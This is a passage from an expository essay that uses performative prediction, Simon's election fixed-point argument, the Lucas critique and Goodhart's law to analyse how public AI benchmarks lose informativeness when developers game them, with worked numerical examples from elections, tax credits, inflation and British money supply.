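# Performative prediction, the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law as models of AI benchmarks that change what they measure

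## When publishing a measure changes what is measured

Performativity is the effect of a published prediction or measure on the thing it predicts or measures. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but polls can influence voters, economic forecasts can influence firms, and applicants can adapt to a scoring formula once they learn how it works. Several fields identified this problem independently. In macroeconomics, the Lucas critique concerns relations in the data that hold only under one policy. Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated for university audit, concerns measures that lose their value once people treat them as targets. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that dates from 2020, provides a general mathematical framework for models whose use changes the data they predict. Public benchmarks for comparing AI systems raise the same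 question of whether a measure remains informative after those it measures have reacted to it.

Colombia's system of poverty scores shows this effect. The government scored each household from a survey, and households below a cut-off qualified for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in a 2011 *American Economic Journal* article that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the cut-off, at about the time the scoring formula reached local officials. The break appeared because somebody was adjusting the entries, not because households' poverty jumped at that point. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, cite the study as an example of a general pattern in which an agency allocates benefits by a prediction, people adapt, and the relationships behind the prediction break down.

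Publishing a measure can change the thing it measures as well as the record of it. In the survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, people who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. AI tests are subject to both effects, which is partly why they are hard to analyse.

### Benchmarks and gaming

Companies train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs on example data are good. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished model can do, so people test it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For example, it might contain a thousand programming problems and give one point for each program that runs correctly. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. The evaluator designs and publishes the benchmark, and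 the developer trains the model.

Hardly anyone cares about those thousand problems for their own sake. People care about deployment value, meaning how well a model does the work they want from it, and they treat the score as a sign of that. Once a leaderboard influences customers and investors, a developer can climb it by building a model that programs better or by gaming, which means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. For example, a developer might train the model on the published problems until it reproduces the answers. Both methods can produce the same score, and most real effort probably mixes them.

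### Three forms of decay and four long-run outcomes

A benchmark can lose value, or decay, in three ways that call for different remedies. We can illustrate these with three models if we assume, unrealistically, that deployment value is observable and measured on the same scale as the score.

| Model | Deployment value | Score when new | Level overstated | Ranking wrong | No discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
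| A | 40 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 97 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 97 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 97 |

In the "level overstated" column, all three developers game the measure equally, and every score rises by 20. A buyer who wants the best of the three still correctly picks C. But for a hospital that requires a value of at least 55, all three models now pass when only C should. If someone can estimate the inflation, subtracting it corrects the scores.

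In the "ranking wrong" column, only A's developer games the benchmark. The buyer chooses A and gets 40 instead of the available 60. This is worse than having no benchmark, because a buyer choosing at random would get 50 on average.

When every model scores 97, the buyer is back to choosing at random, and subtraction cannot help because there are no differences left to correct. This form of decay can happen without gaming, since three honest developers may have built models that master every task in the set but still differ at work outside it.

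Decay describes a measure at one moment. Over a longer run, publisher and measured keep reacting to each other, and four outcomes are possible:

- An informative equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which neither the publisher of the measure nor those measured has reason to change, given what the other does. Developers may still game here, but the scores continue to say something about deployment value.
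- An uninformative equilibrium. Nobody has reason to change, and the scores carry no information. Each developer games because the others do, and would lose by stopping alone.
- A cycle. The evaluator brings out new tasks, scores inform for a while, developers learn to game them, and the evaluator replaces the tasks again.
- Drift. The measure goes on losing value, or costs more and more to keep up, and no resting level exists.

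A benchmark heading toward an uninformative equilibrium can look the same for years as one that is drifting or one that has lost some value but will soon stop losing more. Telling them apart requires a model of how people react to the benchmark as well as a record of past scores.

### Can a public forecast come true?

The oldest mathematical treatment concerns a simpler case with one forecaster and one number. Oskar Morgenstern took up this case in a 1928 thesis. He held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that affected the outcome being forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, report that he concluded economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible, and that the difficulty extended to predictions about the social world in general.

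Morgenstern's argument has a gap, because a forecast that changes the outcome need not move it away from the forecast. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a viewer watches a clip because a video service predicted they would like it and showed it prominently. Others are self-defeating, as when a traffic service reports a quiet road and so many drivers switch to it that it fills. Morgenstern's pessimism fits the traffic example much better than the video example, but it is not quite right even there.

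Two 1954 papers studied how publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices. Herbert Simon's paper studied elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster doesn't share them. They asked when a public prediction will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it.

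Simon's argument needs only a drawing.

1. Let P be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, in per cent, and V the share she then receives. A rule R connects them, V = R(P). This is a reaction map in its simplest form: put in what the forecaster publishes, and R gives what the public then does.
2. Draw a square with P along the bottom and V up the side, both from 0 to 100. On the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, V equals P, so every forecast that comes true lies on it.
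3. Plot R. At P = 0 the curve starts on the diagonal or above it, because no share is below 0. At P = 100 it ends on the diagonal or below it, because no share is above 100.
4. If R is continuous, a pencil can trace the curve without leaving the paper. A line that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it has to meet it somewhere. At the meeting point P* = R(P*), and a forecaster who publishes P* is right.

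P* is a fixed point of R, meaning that R(P*) = P*. When P is a single number, the proof that a fixed point exists applies the intermediate value theorem to R(P) − P, which is at least 0 at the left end of the range and at most 0 at the right end. When P is several numbers, such as the shares of five parties or the prices of many goods, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous rule that sends a solid ball or box into itself has at least one fixed point.

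Suppose voters expect a candidate to get 40 per cent of the vote, and she would get 46 if no forecast were published. Suppose also that each point a forecast adds to their expectation raises her vote by 0.4 of a point. If voters believe a published forecast of P, her result is V = 46 + 0.4 × (P − 40), or V = 30 + 0.4P. The pollster's private estimate of 46 is correct only if it stays private. If the pollster publishes it, she gets 30 + 0.4 × 46 = 48.4, which is 2.4 points above the forecast. The forecast that is still correct after publication satisfies P = 30 + 0.4P, so P = 50.

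The same method works for an underdog effect of equal strength. If V = 70 − 0.4P, for example, a forecast of 60 produces a vote of 46, but a forecast of 50 again produces a vote of 50. So a published forecast can be accurate even when voters react against it.

The effect of 0.4 is only for illustrating the arithmetic, and real effects are probably much smaller. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, drew on a review of the election research of the time that found no evidence of a large net effect from polls or early returns and some evidence of several small ones. The survey experiment on party sympathy found a bandwagon effect but no underdog effect.

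### Why the reaction must be continuous and bounded

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a small example of what goes wrong when an event's probability does not vary continuously with the published forecast. The probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. Publishing 50 per cent makes the probability 51, while publishing 50.1 makes it 49.1. The probability never equals the forecast, so no single forecast is accurate.

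Jumps like this are common wherever people act on cut-offs. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success falls below a threshold. A company that bought only models scoring above 80 on some benchmark would create the same kind of jump in developers' behaviour.

A continuous reaction guarantees that some forecast will be accurate only if the outcome is bounded. Suppose sellers always set a price two dollars above the one a forecaster announces. The reaction, P + 2, is continuous, but no announced price can be correct, and a forecaster who keeps correcting the announcement will raise it without end. Vote shares and percentage benchmark scores cannot drift like this because they cannot exceed 100. Drift in benchmarks would have to appear in something without a ceiling, such as the money developers spend on gaming them.

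Grunberg and Modigliani described the two conditions as "sufficient, though not necessary". A reaction with a jump may still cross the diagonal somewhere else.

Barrow, a cosmologist, raised a more basic objection in a letter to the *Times Higher Education*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. He is right about the exact theorem. Votes come in whole numbers, and a single contrarian who always does the opposite of what the forecaster announces will defeat every forecast. In a large electorate, though, the error is slight. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the actual count by more than ten votes, the gap between result and forecast changes by at most eleven votes at each step. As the gap goes from positive to negative, it must come within five votes of zero, so at least one forecast will be off by no more than five votes.

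In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied the 1954 question in a model of a whole economy in which traders face uncertain prospects. He showed that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result is therefore best read as refuting Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail, without establishing that they generally succeed.

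### Finding the fixed point

Simon's drawing proves that P* exists, but the pollster still has to find it. The direct way requires knowing R, including how far the public believes the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how demanding this is, because the correct forecast differs for every degree of belief and forecasters may never learn which one applies. In the election example, suppose voters adjust their expectations only half as much as the pollster assumed. The rule becomes V = 38 + 0.2P, and its fixed point is 47.5. If the pollster publishes 50, which would be correct under the original assumption, the vote is 48.

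A pollster can also use trial and error, publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting at 46, the forecast moves to 48.4, then 49.36, then 49.74, and the error shrinks to four tenths of its size each time. Machine-learning researchers have a theorem on when the corresponding procedure, retraining, settles. Trial and error works here because the reaction to each forecast is mild and because the pollster can try again under the same conditions, which few elections allow.

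When the reaction is stronger, the same procedure can cycle forever. Palacio-Vera models "hermits", actors who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers choosing between two routes. Suppose the percentage of drivers who take route A is 100 minus the percentage they expect there. If they expect 40, 60 take it. If they then expect 60, 40 take it, and the road keeps alternating between the two, although an expectation of 50 would have come true. Palacio-Vera finds such permanent cycles when actors correct the whole of their last error. If they correct only part of it, the swings die out. With a correction of three quarters, expectations run 40, 55, 47.5, 51.25 and approach 50. Whether a system settles or cycles can thus depend on how fast people adjust, even when the fixed point is the same.

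Perdomo's main result bears on this gap between existence and discovery. It starts with a forecasting algorithm whose average error shrinks towards zero even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. A public that reacts to forecasts can do no worse than such an adversary, so the guarantee still holds. The forecaster runs the algorithm for many rounds on the real public, then makes each new forecast with one of the algorithm's past forecasting rules, drawn at random. These forecasts are right on average, with an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, however sharply the public's reaction jumps. In the example with the jump at 50, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 and a number just above it will be right on average, though neither number is right alone. The method needs many rounds with a public whose way of reacting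 stays the same throughout.

### More than one true forecast, and true forecasts nobody wants

A continuous curve can also meet the diagonal several times. Bank runs are the classic example. Suppose that 10 per cent of depositors withdraw their money if the forecast is 30 per cent or less, that 90 per cent do if it is 70 or more, and that withdrawals rise steadily in between. Forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 all come true. The forecast of 50 is unstable, because if each result becomes the next forecast, starting at 51 leads to 52, 54, 58, 66, 82 and then 90. Forecasts of 10 and 90 are equally accurate, but announcing 90 helps to break the bank. Palacio-Vera describes an extreme version, in which everyone does what they expect others to do. Any forecast then comes true if the public fully believes it, so accuracy cannot be used to choose among forecasts.

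Even where the true forecast is unique, publishing it may leave people worse informed. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) explains the bandwagon effect as sensible behaviour. Voters who know little about the candidates take a strong poll as a sign of ability, since the poll partly reflects the views of people who know more. But a poll also rises when the electorate's opinions shift towards a candidate, and uninformed voters cannot separate the two causes. They credit some of the shift to ability, so the favoured candidate wins by more than she would have with no polls or with full information. Readers of a leaderboard can make the same mistake when they take a high place as proof of quality.

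The coin-tossing forecaster in Perdomo's example reaches an uninformative equilibrium. Its forecasts are right on average, and no other number would fit the resulting outcomes noticeably better, but they are always about 50 per cent, so they don't help predict whether the event will happen. Their mean squared error (the average squared gap between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1) is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce in that example.

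A forecaster who cared only about the error would announce 0. The event would then happen one time in a hundred, and the error would drop to 0.01. An announcement of 0 is not a fixed point, since the true probability would be 1 per cent, but it gives a smaller error than any announcement near 50. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes this point in general form. Proper scoring rules are payment schemes that reward honest probabilities when the forecast has no influence on the event. When it does, the forecaster can also earn more by making the event more predictable, and may do better by announcing a false probability.

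If announcing a 100 per cent chance that a student will graduate led to graduation 99 times in a hundred, and announcing 0 led to it once in a hundred, the two forecasts would have the same expected squared error. The score would not reflect that graduating is better for the student.

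## The Lucas critique: relations that hold only under one policy rule

Governments act on the economy year after year, and people learn how a government tends to act. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this learning undermines the method economists used to compare policies. They fitted equations to past data, then used them to predict the effects of a different policy. But the equations described how people behaved under the old policy, and people change their behavior when they expect the government to act differently.

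Lucas's paper grew out of a dispute over the Phillips curve, a relation in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. The big forecasting models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas had a draft by April 1973. By early 1975 the United States had seen inflation of 12 per cent and unemployment of 9 per cent within weeks of each other. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, argue that the paper owed much of its success to this timing, because readers took its point about method as an explanation of the crisis.

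### From θ to θ(λ)

Lucas wrote the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) describes the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is what the government sets, such as tax rates, and ε(t) stands for random shocks. F is the form of the equations, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimated from past data, for example the share of each extra dollar of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, they put a planned path of x into the model and calculated y. This works only if θ stays the same whatever path the government chooses.

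Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, and that these depend on what people expect. A household that gets an extra dollar will spend more of it if it expects another one next year. So if a government replaces one-off rebates with a lasting tax cut, the share spent will rise. Lucas therefore described policy by a rule,

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)),

where λ is the list of numbers that define the rule, such as how far the central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by a point, and η(t) is a random departure from it. The economy then follows

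y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

Changing λ alters both what the government does and how everyone else responds to any given government action. An economist who estimates θ under the old rule and uses that estimate to simulate the new rule captures only the change in what the government does.

Economists call the equation with the estimated θ a reduced-form relation. It connects observable quantities, and its coefficients depend on people's tastes, on technology and on the policy in force. The coefficients of a structural relation do not change when the policy does. Lucas proposed estimating the structural relations and deriving from them the θ for each λ. The distinction predates Lucas. Ragnar Frisch wrote in 1938 of "autonomous" relations, which survive changes elsewhere in the economy to varying degrees, and Trygve Haavelmo and Jacob Marschak later discussed the same problem. Marschak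 thought that few policy changes would alter the structure, whereas Lucas thought that they would do so systematically.

### A tax credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Governments have used it to encourage investment during a slump. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of such credits by assuming each one was permanent. Lucas asked what happens if firms know that the credit comes and goes.

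Suppose a machine costs 100 dollars. Lucas took a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent a year. A firm that buys the machine and uses it for a year has spent 114 dollars, counting the cost of capital, and still owns 85 dollars' worth of machine. The year's use has cost it 29 dollars. (Lucas's version includes a tax on profits, which scales all the effects below equally.)

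Now the government offers a credit of 10 per cent. If the credit is permanent, the firm pays 90 dollars, or 102.60 with the cost of capital. The remaining machine is also worth 10 per cent less, 76.50, because anyone can buy a new one at the reduced price. The year's use therefore costs 26.10, which is 2.90 less than without the credit. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm still pays 102.60, but the remaining machine is worth the full 85 next year, so the year's use costs 17.60.

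Even in years without a credit, a firm that expects one soon has a reason to wait, because a machine bought at full price loses value when the credit arrives. Suppose each machine makes one unit of output a year, competition pushes the expected price of a unit down to the yearly cost of a machine, and customers buy 1,000 − 10P units at a price of P dollars.

| What firms expect of the credit | Yearly cost without credit | Yearly cost with credit | Extra machines when the credit comes on |
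|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely ever to come; permanent if it does | 29.0 | 26.1 | 29 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 131 |
| Switches on and off nearly every year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 199 |

The top row is the case Hall and Jorgenson implicitly assumed. The true effect is about 4.5 times as large in the middle row, which Lucas considered the more realistic pattern, and about 7 times as large in the bottom row.

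Let q be the chance that a credit appears next year if there is none now, and p the chance that an existing credit continues. If r is the cost of capital and δ is depreciation, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ). This is about r + δ, or 0.29, when q is near 0 and p is near 1. It is 1.31 when q = 1/5 and p = 0, and about 1.99 when q is near 1 and p is near 0.

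Lucas offered these ratios only as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms install all the equipment they want within a year, and expected slower adjustment to lower the ratios somewhat. The ratios measure the effect of the credit coming on under a known rule, which differs from the effect of adopting the rule. In the middle row, firms buy 17 fewer machines in every year without the credit than they would if no such rule existed, so a government that counted only the years with the credit would overestimate the policy's effect.

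### Rational expectations as an equilibrium condition

The firms in this example have correct beliefs about p and q. Lucas took this assumption from John Muth, who called it rational expectations. Under this assumption, people act on the true probabilities, given the information they have. They can still be wrong in any particular year, but they don't make systematic errors that their own information would have let them correct.

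Rational expectations is better understood as an equilibrium condition than as a claim about how clever people are. Suppose that there is no tax credit, that a machine costs 29 dollars a year, and that firms expect to sell each unit for 40 dollars next year. If they respond by installing 900 machines, the market-clearing price is 10 dollars, far below what they expected. If they expect 20 dollars, they buy nothing, output shrinks and the price rises well above 20. Only an expectation of 29 dollars leads firms to install the 710 machines that make the price 29. This is the same kind of fixed point as in Simon's election drawing, except that the people who react to the forecast also make it. θ(λ) describes behaviour at the fixed point, which moves when the policy rule changes.

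Lucas claimed only that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy when the outsiders and the people agree on what the policy is. He denied assuming that people understand policy instantly. Franco Modigliani, a leading Keynesian, accepted that policy can change the structure of the economy, but he thought it absurd to assume, as some of Lucas's allies did, that everybody believes a particular theory of money. Lawrence Klein, who built some of the models being criticized, complained that economists were using the same data both to generate expectations and to estimate the model that contained them. He wanted to study directly how people form expectations.

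The theory also has an internal difficulty, because more than one pattern of behaviour may fit a policy rule even if everyone knows the rule and has rational expectations. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) analyses a central bank that raises interest rates by only 0.4 of a point for each point of inflation. If people expect higher inflation under that rule, borrowing looks cheaper to them, so they spend more and inflation rises. Many paths of inflation are therefore consistent with the same rule, whereas a stronger response leaves only one.

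### Why permanent inflation buys no output

Lucas's model of the Phillips curve starts with sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. Producing more is profitable if only their own price has gone up, but not if all prices have gone up together. A seller whose price is higher than expected must therefore guess how much of the difference is specific to their own market.

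Let σ² be the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and τ² the variance of individual prices around the general level. If both are normally distributed, the best guess attributes the share

w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any surprise to the seller's own market. Averaging over all markets gives

output = trend + βw(P − P̄),

where P is the logarithm of the general price level, P̄ is the level people expected, and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise in their relative price.

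With β = 1 and τ² = 4, suppose the general price level is 5 per cent higher than people expected. If σ² = 1, then w = 0.8 and output rises 4 per cent above trend. If σ² = 4, w falls to 0.5 and the gain to 2.5 per cent, and if σ² = 36, w is 0.1 and the gain is only half a per cent. Where the general price level is volatile, sellers have learned to attribute most of the price changes they see to inflation. The curve flattens because governments have used it or have been erratic for other reasons.

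The relation also shifts when expected inflation changes. Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent for decades with w = 0.8. Output is then 0.8 × (inflation − 2) per cent above trend. An economist who plots the data finds that output was 2.4 per cent above trend in years of 5 per cent inflation, and the relation looks stable. If the government now aims for 5 per cent every year, sellers come to expect 5, and output above trend is 0.8 × (5 − 5) = 0. The data showed a real relation between output and unexpected inflation, but sellers come to expect the inflation that a permanent policy produces. To get the 2.4 per cent back, the government would need inflation of 8 per cent, and then 11 once people expected 8. If the government insists on keeping the gain, inflation never settles, which is the outcome called drift in the opening section.

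Economists had tried to test for this by regressing output on present and past inflation and adding up the coefficients. They took a sum above zero to mean a permanent trade-off. Lucas showed that the test fails. Suppose half of each year's inflation carries over into the next, and sellers know it. They then expect half of last year's inflation plus a constant, and output depends on 0.8 times this year's inflation minus 0.4 times last year's. The coefficients add up to 0.4, so the economist concludes that each point of permanent inflation raises output by 0.4 per cent. The true figure is zero, because a permanently higher rate also raises the constant in sellers' expectations, which the regression treats as fixed.

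### Settled rules and ad hoc changes

Lucas drew two predictions from θ(λ). If a government changes its rule openly and people understand the change, their behaviour should settle into a new pattern, and economists have some hope of forecasting it by estimating how θ has varied with λ in the past. If the government makes a string of unexplained decisions, people learn what it is doing only gradually and may take much of it for noise, so the parameters drift unpredictably. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence."

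Lucas accepted that an official with discretion to decide case by case might do better than any rule, but he saw no way to establish this from data, because economists can evaluate only policies that people can form expectations about.

Lucas thought this drift was already visible in how forecasters worked. They seldom used data from before 1947, they kept re-estimating their equations, and when recent predictions had been too high, they lowered the equation's constant by the average error. These practices improved their forecasts for the next few quarters. He compared them to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a small random step each period. Someone who tracks such a θ can forecast the next quarter well, but uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts reach further ahead. A good record of short-term forecasts therefore doesn't show that a model can compare policies.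 People may also adjust to a new policy immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households that know it will end keep up their spending out of a smaller income, so the share of income they spend jumps at once.

The critique does not apply to much everyday policy. Kocherlakota, in *Practical Policy Evaluation*, considers an official making one decision in a long series of similar ones, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point. Under fairly weak conditions, the official can find the best response by ordinary regression on past data, because the decision follows a pattern people already expect.

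Following Lucas's advice only makes people's response to a published measure predictable. Once the public has learned to expect 5 per cent inflation, for example, the equilibrium is settled but the policy achieves nothing. Telling people the rule also doesn't require disclosing every decision made under it. An examiner can publish the syllabus and the marking scheme and keep the questions secret.

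### If people expect the rule itself to change

Lucas and Thomas Sargent developed a method from the critique. They estimated how private decisions depend on the policy rule, then simulated the economy under different rules. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon (1984), in a note also titled *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the critique also applies to this method. The people in the simulations believe that the present rule will last forever, while the economist is studying what happens when it changes. If rules can change, rational people will know this and take it into account in their decisions.

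*Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (Grossman, 1984) illustrates the objection with engineering students. Fewer people enrol when the cost of studying rises today. More enrol when they expect a higher cost next year, since some then enrol early, but this effect is weaker. Suppose that a 1,000-dollar rise in today's cost puts off 100 students, and that an expected rise of 1,000 dollars next year brings forward 60. If the government raises the cost permanently by 1,000 dollars, 40 fewer enrol, which is the answer Lucas and Sargent's method gives. But suppose that policy on costs tends to revert, so that people expect only half of any increase to last into the next year. The expected rise then brings forward 30 students instead of 60, and enrolment falls by 70.

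Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The fall of 40 is the difference between two worlds, each with its own permanent policy. The fall of 70 is a forecast of what happens when policy changes in a world where it changes from time to time. The two are equal only if people expect every change to last.

Sargent conceded that the method contained an "internal contradiction" but went on using it. He and Neil Wallace had seen the problem in 1976. They argued in the method's defence that a theory which also predicts every change of rule leaves the policymaker no freedom, so advice would have no purpose. Grossman disagreed and proposed to model policymakers as people who choose under constraints and are influenced partly by advice. The contradiction does little harm when changes of rule are rare and people expect them to last, but it matters a great deal when the authority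 revises its rule often, because people then respond to the pattern of revisions.

### How far parameters have moved in practice

Hardly anyone disputed Lucas's logic, so economists argued instead about whether the effect was big enough to matter. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited the 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested it on British data on money holdings. They checked whether the coefficients of a relation stayed constant when the process behind its explanatory variables changed, and concluded that the critique did not apply. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), reports that the support in the literature disappears once questionably specified models are discounted.

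Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how such results could arise when the critique is true by construction. The US Federal Reserve seems to have changed its rule around 1980. By one estimate, it raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch simulated economies whose people look ahead and know the rule, with thirty years under an early rule and thirty under a later one. He then fitted the kind of model Lucas had criticized, which explains output and inflation only by past values, and tested whether its coefficients changed when the rule did.

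The relations had shifted, but the test seldom detected it. In 5,000 samples for each combination of model and rules, it found a break at most 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance if nothing had changed. When the simulated economy was about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate was 45 per cent. Rudebusch concluded that the shifts were hard to detect and also economically modest, because the simulated paths of output and inflation changed little.

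Whether the change is "modest" depends on the question. In one of his cases, the coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 under the early rule and 0.73 under the later one. Taken alone, the equation implies that a lasting one-point push to inflation eventually raises it by 10 points under the early rule and 3.7 under the later one. The test found a break in that equation in only 13.4 per cent of samples. So even with thirty years of data under each rule, an economist would usually miss a change that greatly affects long-run predictions, even if it makes little difference over the next few quarters.

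Other work suggests that the tests were too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, also simulated an economy in which the critique matters, and found that the test Ericsson and Irons used cannot detect it in samples of realistic size. Rudebusch replied that Lindé's model fits actual economic fluctuations poorly. Lubik and Surico identified a more specific fault in the usual tests, which assume that random errors are equally large before and after the change. The Federal Reserve's new rule also made the economy calmer, so the big errors of the 1970s hide the change in coefficients. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual US data. They also simulated a move from a rule too weak to pin down inflation to one strong enough to do so. Rudebusch had left this case out because he raised the early rules' response to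 inflation to keep his simulations stable.

Lucas recommended deriving a model's equations from firms and households that plan ahead, but models built this way can also be unstable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, fitted planning models of this kind and a backward-looking model, which used only past values, to US data from 1966 to 1997. They tested for breaks at three dates when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures or its chairman. The backward-looking model passed and the planning models failed. The simplest planning model failed overwhelmingly, though only because the constants in its equations shifted. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the break date from the data instead, the backward-looking model also failed, but less badly than the planning models. These results don't refute Lucas's argument, which doesn't imply that any particular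 account of people's planning is right. They do show that a model can include θ(λ) and still get it wrong.

*Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes tests that the Keynesians had meanwhile run of their own. Alan Blinder fitted a Phillips curve to data from 1955 to 1987 and found no significant shift in the coefficients on past inflation. He and others blamed 1970s inflation on supply shocks such as rising oil prices. Stanley Fischer complained in print that the critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support. Lucas wrote to him that there was a mountain of evidence, and Fischer replied that it consisted of examples, not demonstrations.

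Olivier Blanchard's test is perhaps the most instructive because it covers two relations across the same change of policy. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, switched to controlling the money supply to bring inflation down. Blanchard took a Phillips curve that forecasters had estimated in 1978 and added the later years one at a time. Its coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. But the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates shifted, and he judged it very much subject to the Lucas critique.

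Bond traders earn money by anticipating the central bank, while most people who negotiate wages have little reason to study its procedures. Edmond Malinvaud similarly argued that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. If that is right, how much people change their behavior depends on how closely they watch the policy rule and how much they gain by adapting to it. Companies that build AI models and advertise their benchmark scores are probably more like the bond traders.

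## Goodhart and Strathern: why a target stops telling cases apart

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser on monetary policy at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once an authority puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version is now better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was talking about the relation between the money supply and national income, which central banks wanted to use, and Strathern about examination grades. The measures fail in different ways, though people quote the two as one law, and in Strathern's example it is easy to calculate how much information is lost.

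### British money after 1971

Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, reviewed Britain's recent attempts to control its money supply. The regularity he examined was the demand for money, or how much money people and firms choose to hold given their incomes, prices and interest rates. Economists count money narrowly as M1, roughly cash and current accounts, or broadly as M3, which adds deposits that earn interest. If the demand for money is stable, a central bank can work out which interest rate will produce a given growth in money, and use that growth to influence spending and inflation. Bank of England economists found a fairly stable relation in 1970, and two years later a colleague judged such equations accurate enough to guide policy.

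Until September 1971, the big high-street banks agreed among themselves what interest to pay on deposits, and the authorities capped how much banks could lend. The authorities' "new approach" then ended both arrangements. The high-street banks began to bid against other banks for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank at interest. Private holdings of these certificates rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in fifteen months.

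In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England paper of September 1974, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten. In eight of them it missed by more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the equation still holds. The M1 equation missed by that much only twice. M1 grew by about 20 per cent over the period and M3 by about 75 per cent, while companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled.

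Under the old rules, a company treasurer had good reason to move cash out of the bank when interest rates rose elsewhere. After 1971 the rate on large deposits rose too, so the money could stay. Banks were also slow to change their lending rates, and companies could at times borrow at a lower rate than the money market paid on deposits. If a company borrowed at 10 per cent and deposited at 11, each £1 million it redeposited earned it £10,000 a year and added £1 million to M3, although nobody had spent or produced anything more. Hacche thought this "round tripping" caused sharp short-term swings in M3 but probably had no lasting effect on its growth. He attributed most of the error to the new competition for deposits. When he added the rate on certificates of deposit to the equation, it explained M3 better, though still not completely.

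This is closer to the Lucas critique than to gaming, because behaviour changed when the authorities changed the regime. The companies that moved their cash in 1972 were not trying to raise M3, and Britain published no target for it until 1976. By 1978, when the Bank published *A transactions demand for money*, attention in Britain had fixed on how every earlier money-demand equation had apparently broken down since about 1972.

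The evidence that targeting itself did harm comes from a comparison across countries. In a later reference entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalled that each country had tended to target whichever kind of money had the steadiest past relation with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen ones. Some decline was inevitable, because the relation with the best record out of several usually owes part of that record to luck. But losing that luck should bring the chosen relation down to the level of the others, not below it. So if Goodhart remembered the pattern correctly, targeting probably had an effect, though he gave no figures.

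### From a regularity to any measure

Keith Hoskin, who studied the history of accounting and examinations, reworded Goodhart's law in a 1996 chapter on accountability as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern cited him a year later and gave the sentence its familiar form.

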